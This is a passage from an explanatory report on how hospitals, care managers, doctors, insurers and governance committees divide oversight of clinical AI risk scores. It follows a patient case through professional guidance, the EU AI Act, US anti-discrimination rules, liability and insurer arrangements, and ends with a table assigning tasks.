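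The last possibility is a central committee that owns the model and receives fault reports from frontline staff. The committee can do nothing for Ruth this afternoon, but it can see reports from other clinics, which her care manager can't. If six other reports mention hospital stays in other states, the committee can ask the analytics team to check how many such stays are missing, and it can warn every clinic. This only works if staff know where to send reports, and many providers are unaware of their organisation's AI policies, according to Healthcare Dive.

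Organisations will usually need some of each arrangement. In Ruth's case, the clinician on duty should deal with her breathlessness, the care manager should offer her a place, and the committee should investigate the missing hospital stay. The team should discuss her only if those steps don't settle what she needs.

### What case managers' professional bodies say

Professional bodies for case managers agree that AI should support their members' judgement, but they give much less guidance on what a case manager may decide alone.

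The American Case Management Association has the most detailed position. *ACMA's AI in Case Management* calls for clear decision rights, escalation routes, and a clinician's sign-off whenever patient safety, education or a move between care settings needs closer attention. It accepts risk stratification for discharge planning if there are safety nets for exceptions, such as triggers to involve a nurse or doctor, automatic flags for social needs, and team rounds. These would work well for a hospital inpatient, but Ruth is at home and nobody discusses her on rounds. An outpatient programme needs its own safety net, such as a phone number that patients can still use after they leave.

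ACMA also wants a designated person with case management expertise to approve and monitor all case management content in an AI system. IT staff may help with technical work but must not validate that content. This makes sense because a data scientist may not know that a patient who lives alone on the third floor needs a different discharge plan. ACMA recommends that this person hold its own certification, which it has an interest in promoting.

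The statement is less clear about which tasks software can take over. It lists automating referrals and authorisations both among the functions suited to AI and among the areas that "demand human leadership and cannot be delegated". A hospital that adopts the statement will have to decide this itself, probably by letting software prepare a request and having a case manager check it before it goes out.

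An older issue brief from the Commission for Case Manager Certification (CCMC) likewise describes AI as a tool to augment professional judgement, never to replace or override it. In *Unlocking the Power of AI in Case Management*, a post on the commission's blog, Barr (2024) noted that the use of AI in case management had received little attention. At the Case Management Society of America (CMSA), Coulter wrote a column after asking ChatGPT about the profession's future. She calls case managers' expertise, compassion and judgement "irreplaceable", though her column is not a formal standard.

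None of this settles whose judgement should prevail when professionals disagree. Ruth's care manager may want to enrol her while her doctor thinks the low score is about right, and both would be using professional judgement.

Scope of practice, the work a person's licence allows, partly determines how oversight is divided. Ruth's care manager could be a nurse, who can assess her breathing, or a social worker, who may not be allowed to. The protocol should therefore assign clinical tasks by licence instead of job title. If a social worker hears that Ruth can't lie flat, she should only have to recognise that the symptom is on the list and phone a clinician, without judging how serious it is.

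### The AMA and the Joint Commission

The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) gives doctors the leading role in deciding who does what. They would help define which work should remain under their leadership and which work other staff, patients or technology can safely support. The framework lists five lasting responsibilities for doctors: preserving trust, using clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. The AMA developed it with the Digital Medicine Society, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

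*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), is about hospital governance. The Joint Commission is the main US hospital accreditor, and CHAI includes health systems, patient groups and technology companies.

| | AMA framework | Joint Commission and CHAI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Doctors, together with other clinical professionals | A governance group, and a designated person with technology expertise |
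| Judging one patient's case | Doctors decide, and step in when technology fails a patient | No rule about who decides |
| Checking the model | Doctors contribute to continuous evaluation | Written policies name the people responsible, and the board gets regular updates |
| Reporting faults | Doctors identify unintended consequences | Staff use internal incident systems; the organisation shares events confidentially with an outside body |
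| Case managers | Not named | Not named, although the guidance covers care coordination and management tools |

The two documents are compatible because the AMA document mostly covers judging cases, while the Joint Commission and CHAI document mostly covers the model. Neither gives much help with running the review process. A hospital could follow both and still have nobody responsible for noticing that 60 flagged patients have waited three weeks for review.

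The AMA represents doctors, so its preference for their leadership isn't surprising. Its argument is strongest for medical decisions and weaker for finding Ruth transport or deciding which care manager has room for her. *AMA's A Shared Roadmap for Defining the Physician's Role* acknowledges that administrative work and staff shortages already keep doctors from making full use of their training. Giving doctors more oversight work without more time would make the problem worse.

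The AMA has taken a firmer position on insurers, adopting policies in 2026 that oppose using "autonomous or semiautonomous AI systems" as substitutes for a doctor's review (Pierce, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*). The nH Predict dispute suggests that requiring a doctor's review protects patients only if the doctor has time to disagree with the AI.

A care management list should be checked as often as tools that inform or drive clinical decisions, because it affects who gets a nurse's help. The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance recommends checking those tools more often than tools that help with administration or documentation. But it groups care coordination and management with scheduling and clinical documentation, as "care support services", so a hospital could wrongly conclude that its list needs only occasional checks.

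The guidance is voluntary, and CHAI (2025) said organisations could interpret it flexibly. More detailed playbooks followed on 27 May 2026, according to CHAI (2026). Slides about them on the website of CHCANYS, an association of New York community health centres, list four recommended first steps: appoint a governance lead, form a committee from several departments, create an intake process for new tools, and define escalation and override paths, the step that would help Ruth most.

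The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification a week after CHAI's AI governance playbooks came out. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, it covers how a hospital governs AI and does not validate individual products, so a certified hospital can still use a model that misses most of the patients who need help.

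### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will make part of this division of work a legal requirement for tools it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

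Those four requirements closely match what Ruth's care manager needs, but "support" is vague. The Act doesn't set a minimum time per case, so a hospital could train its reviewers well, give them full authority and still assign them 100 cases a day. Regulators or courts may have to decide whether that counts as the necessary support.

A care management or deterioration model can be high-risk under the Act in two main ways. First, it may be a medical device that needs approval from an outside assessor, which depends on what the manufacturer says the software is for. Second, it may have a use that the Act lists as high-risk, such as triaging emergency patients or deciding, by or on behalf of a public authority, who is eligible for essential services like healthcare. A ward alert that guides treatment will probably qualify as a device. A public health service's care management model might qualify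 under the second category if its score effectively decides who gets a place. A private clinic's list that only suggests whom to phone may fall outside both categories, so each organisation needs to check its own tool.

*The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties, but the EU has since postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For a large organisation, fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

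Hospitals will probably need the extra time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. They also note that the Act doesn't require a governance committee, although they recommend one.

Their invented example of a cancer centre shows how a hospital could divide the duties. A group of specialists decides each patient's treatment and must discuss any case where the software disagrees with their first view. A senior doctor keeps a log of problems that staff report. The governance committee sends the hospital's board a quarterly report that includes how often clinicians overrode the software. One named clinical lead can switch off the recommendations immediately. A care management programme could copy this structure, with a care manager replacing the specialists, but it would see far more patients and couldn't discuss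 each one.

### The US anti-discrimination rule

American organisations have a legal duty of their own under section 92.210 of Title 45 of the federal regulations. The US health department (HHS) published it in the Federal Register (2024) as part of a wider rule against discrimination in healthcare. The text, in the *Code of Federal Regulations' Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, imposes three requirements on covered organisations:

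1. They must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of these tools.
2. They must make reasonable, continuing efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics.
3. They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

*Connecticut General Assembly's ACA Section 1557 Fact Sheet* says the wider rule covers recipients of federal financial assistance, programmes that HHS runs, and health insurance exchanges. That includes most hospitals and many insurers. *Crowell & Moring's HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* says the definition of a tool includes paper flowcharts and tools that determine eligibility for care. *Manatt's HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* also lists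 risk assessment tools, so a care management score would normally be covered. *eCFR's Title 45* shows that Part 92, which contains the section, was still in force in the edition of the code dated 13 July 2026.

The duty to identify risky tools depends on a model's inputs, so it could miss bias that comes from the label (the outcome the model is trained to predict), as in the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The general ban on discrimination could still apply to a hospital using such a model, so the hospital should check the model's results for different groups as well as its inputs.

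A care manager can't do either check, because she doesn't see the full list of inputs or the results for all patients. The organisation is responsible for both, and its contract with the vendor should require a list of the inputs.

### Liability for following or rejecting a score

American law does not yet make clear who pays when an AI tool contributes to harm. *New guidance on responsible use of AI (2026)* says it is unclear who has to set the rules, validate the models and pay when things go wrong, and that the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance leaves many details to healthcare organisations. The AMA lobbies on doctors' liability for using AI.

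Under ordinary negligence law, courts generally ask whether a clinician acted as a reasonable colleague would have in the same situation, and a risk score is only one fact about that situation. If Ruth's care manager told the doctor about the breathlessness and the doctor did nothing because the score was 9%, the score would be a poor defence, since it estimates the chance of an admission over a year and can't rule out an emergency today. The doctor would have a better defence if she had examined Ruth, found her lungs clear and arranged to see her again on Friday.

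Rejecting a high score can be reasonable for the same reason. Suppose a nurse removes a patient from the list because he moved into a nursing home with its own care team, and he later goes into hospital. Her decision was sensible given what she knew, and a one-line note would show why she made it. Following a high score can also cause harm, for example if a doctor abruptly stops a patient's opioids because software labelled the patient "very high" risk. The doctor would have to justify stopping the medicine, whatever the score was.

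The organisation may be liable for failures that no individual clinician controls, such as buying a model without testing it on local patients, ignoring fault reports or giving reviewers too many cases. Its records could then become evidence, like the oversight documents that UnitedHealth Group had to hand over in the nH Predict case. Some managers may respond by writing less down, which could leave the organisation unable to show that it acted on the faults its staff reported.

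Contracts can shift the cost of a model failure between a vendor and a hospital, so the hospital should check who pays if a bad update makes the model fail. It should also tell staff in writing that it will support them when they override a score for a documented clinical reason, so that fear of blame doesn't stop them.

### When an insurer runs the model

The duties become harder to divide when an insurer scores the patients and sends a list to their practices, because the insurer is responsible for the model while the practice judges the cases. Each has information that the other lacks. Ruth's insurer will eventually receive a claim for her out-of-state hospital stay, but her clinic may never learn of it. Her clinic knows that she is sleeping in an armchair, which won't appear in any claim.

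A practice may know almost nothing about how the insurer chose the patients on its list. UnitedHealthcare selected Medicaid members in 15 states for complex case management if they had been in the top 5% for spending and a proprietary risk score predicted that they would stay there. *High-cost high-need patients in Medicaid* reports that the study's UCLA researchers could not see the score's components or how the company had developed and validated it, although they had data on 484,328 of the eligible members. A clinic that receives only a list is unlikely to learn more. It should at least ask what the score predicts, because one based on spending may share the weakness of the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

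Doctors can find such lists useful and still disagree with them. In *A tailored programme to implement recommendations for multimorbid patients with polypharmacy*, practices received lists, drawn from insurance claims, of patients who might benefit from a medicine review. In a survey, 80% of the GPs in the programme rated the list as at least partly helpful. In interviews, some said they would have preferred to include other patients, and one said that a patient on the list who took insulin was not really at risk. It is unclear from the study whether that GP was right or had overlooked someone who seemed well. The study concerned medicine reviews, not care management, but it shows why a list should come with a way for doctors to reply.

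A practice has too few flagged patients from each insurer to monitor that insurer's model itself. Suppose a practice has ten flagged patients from each of four insurers. If three of one insurer's ten go into hospital, the likely range for that model's PPV is about 11% to 60%, which is too wide to be useful. The insurer can pool results from hundreds of practices, so it should do the monitoring and send each practice the results. North Carolina's file exchange, in which practices return their own assessment of each patient, would also let insurers learn from disagreements.

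A written agreement between the insurer and the practice should cover:

- what the score predicts, and how old its data are
- who contacts each patient, so that Ruth doesn't get two calls or none
- how the practice can add a patient, and how quickly the insurer has to answer
- who investigates a suspected fault, and who tells the practice the result

Without the right to add patients to the insurer's programme, Ruth's care manager could be certain that Ruth needs help and still be unable to enrol her.

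### Assigning the tasks

The table below combines recommendations from ACMA, the AMA, the Joint Commission and CHAI with lessons from Ruth's case. None of those organisations has endorsed it, and no study has tested it as a whole. In a small clinic, one person may fill several roles, as long as concerns about that person's decisions are escalated to someone else.

| Task | Role | Deputy | Escalation route |
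|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to urgent symptoms, whatever the score | Treating clinician | Clinician on duty | Emergency services |
| Add a patient with a low score | Care manager | Another care manager | Medical director, if there is no place or the doctor disagrees |
| Remove a patient for clinical reasons | Care manager with treating clinician | Another care manager with the clinician on duty | Medical director |
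| Decide a complex or disputed case | Multidisciplinary team, with one member named to act | Medical director, if the case can't wait for a meeting | Chief medical officer |
| Refuse or end insured care on medical grounds | Insurer's doctor with relevant expertise | Another qualified doctor | Appeal to someone who wasn't involved |
| Assign cases, track deadlines and keep the override log | Programme manager | Senior care manager | Medical director |
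| Approve the protocol and other case management content | Case management lead | Senior care manager | Governance committee |
| Check the data and the model's performance | Analytics lead | Second analyst or outside partner | Governance committee and vendor |
| Check for discrimination | Compliance officer with analytics lead | Legal counsel | Governance committee, then the board |
| Pause the model | Person on call for the programme | Medical director | Executive responsible for AI |
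| Choose the label and threshold, and approve a restart | Governance committee, chaired by the responsible executive | Chief medical officer as chair | The board |
| Correct faults in an insurer's list | Insurer's analytics lead, after a report from the practice | Insurer's programme manager | Insurer's medical director, then the regulator |
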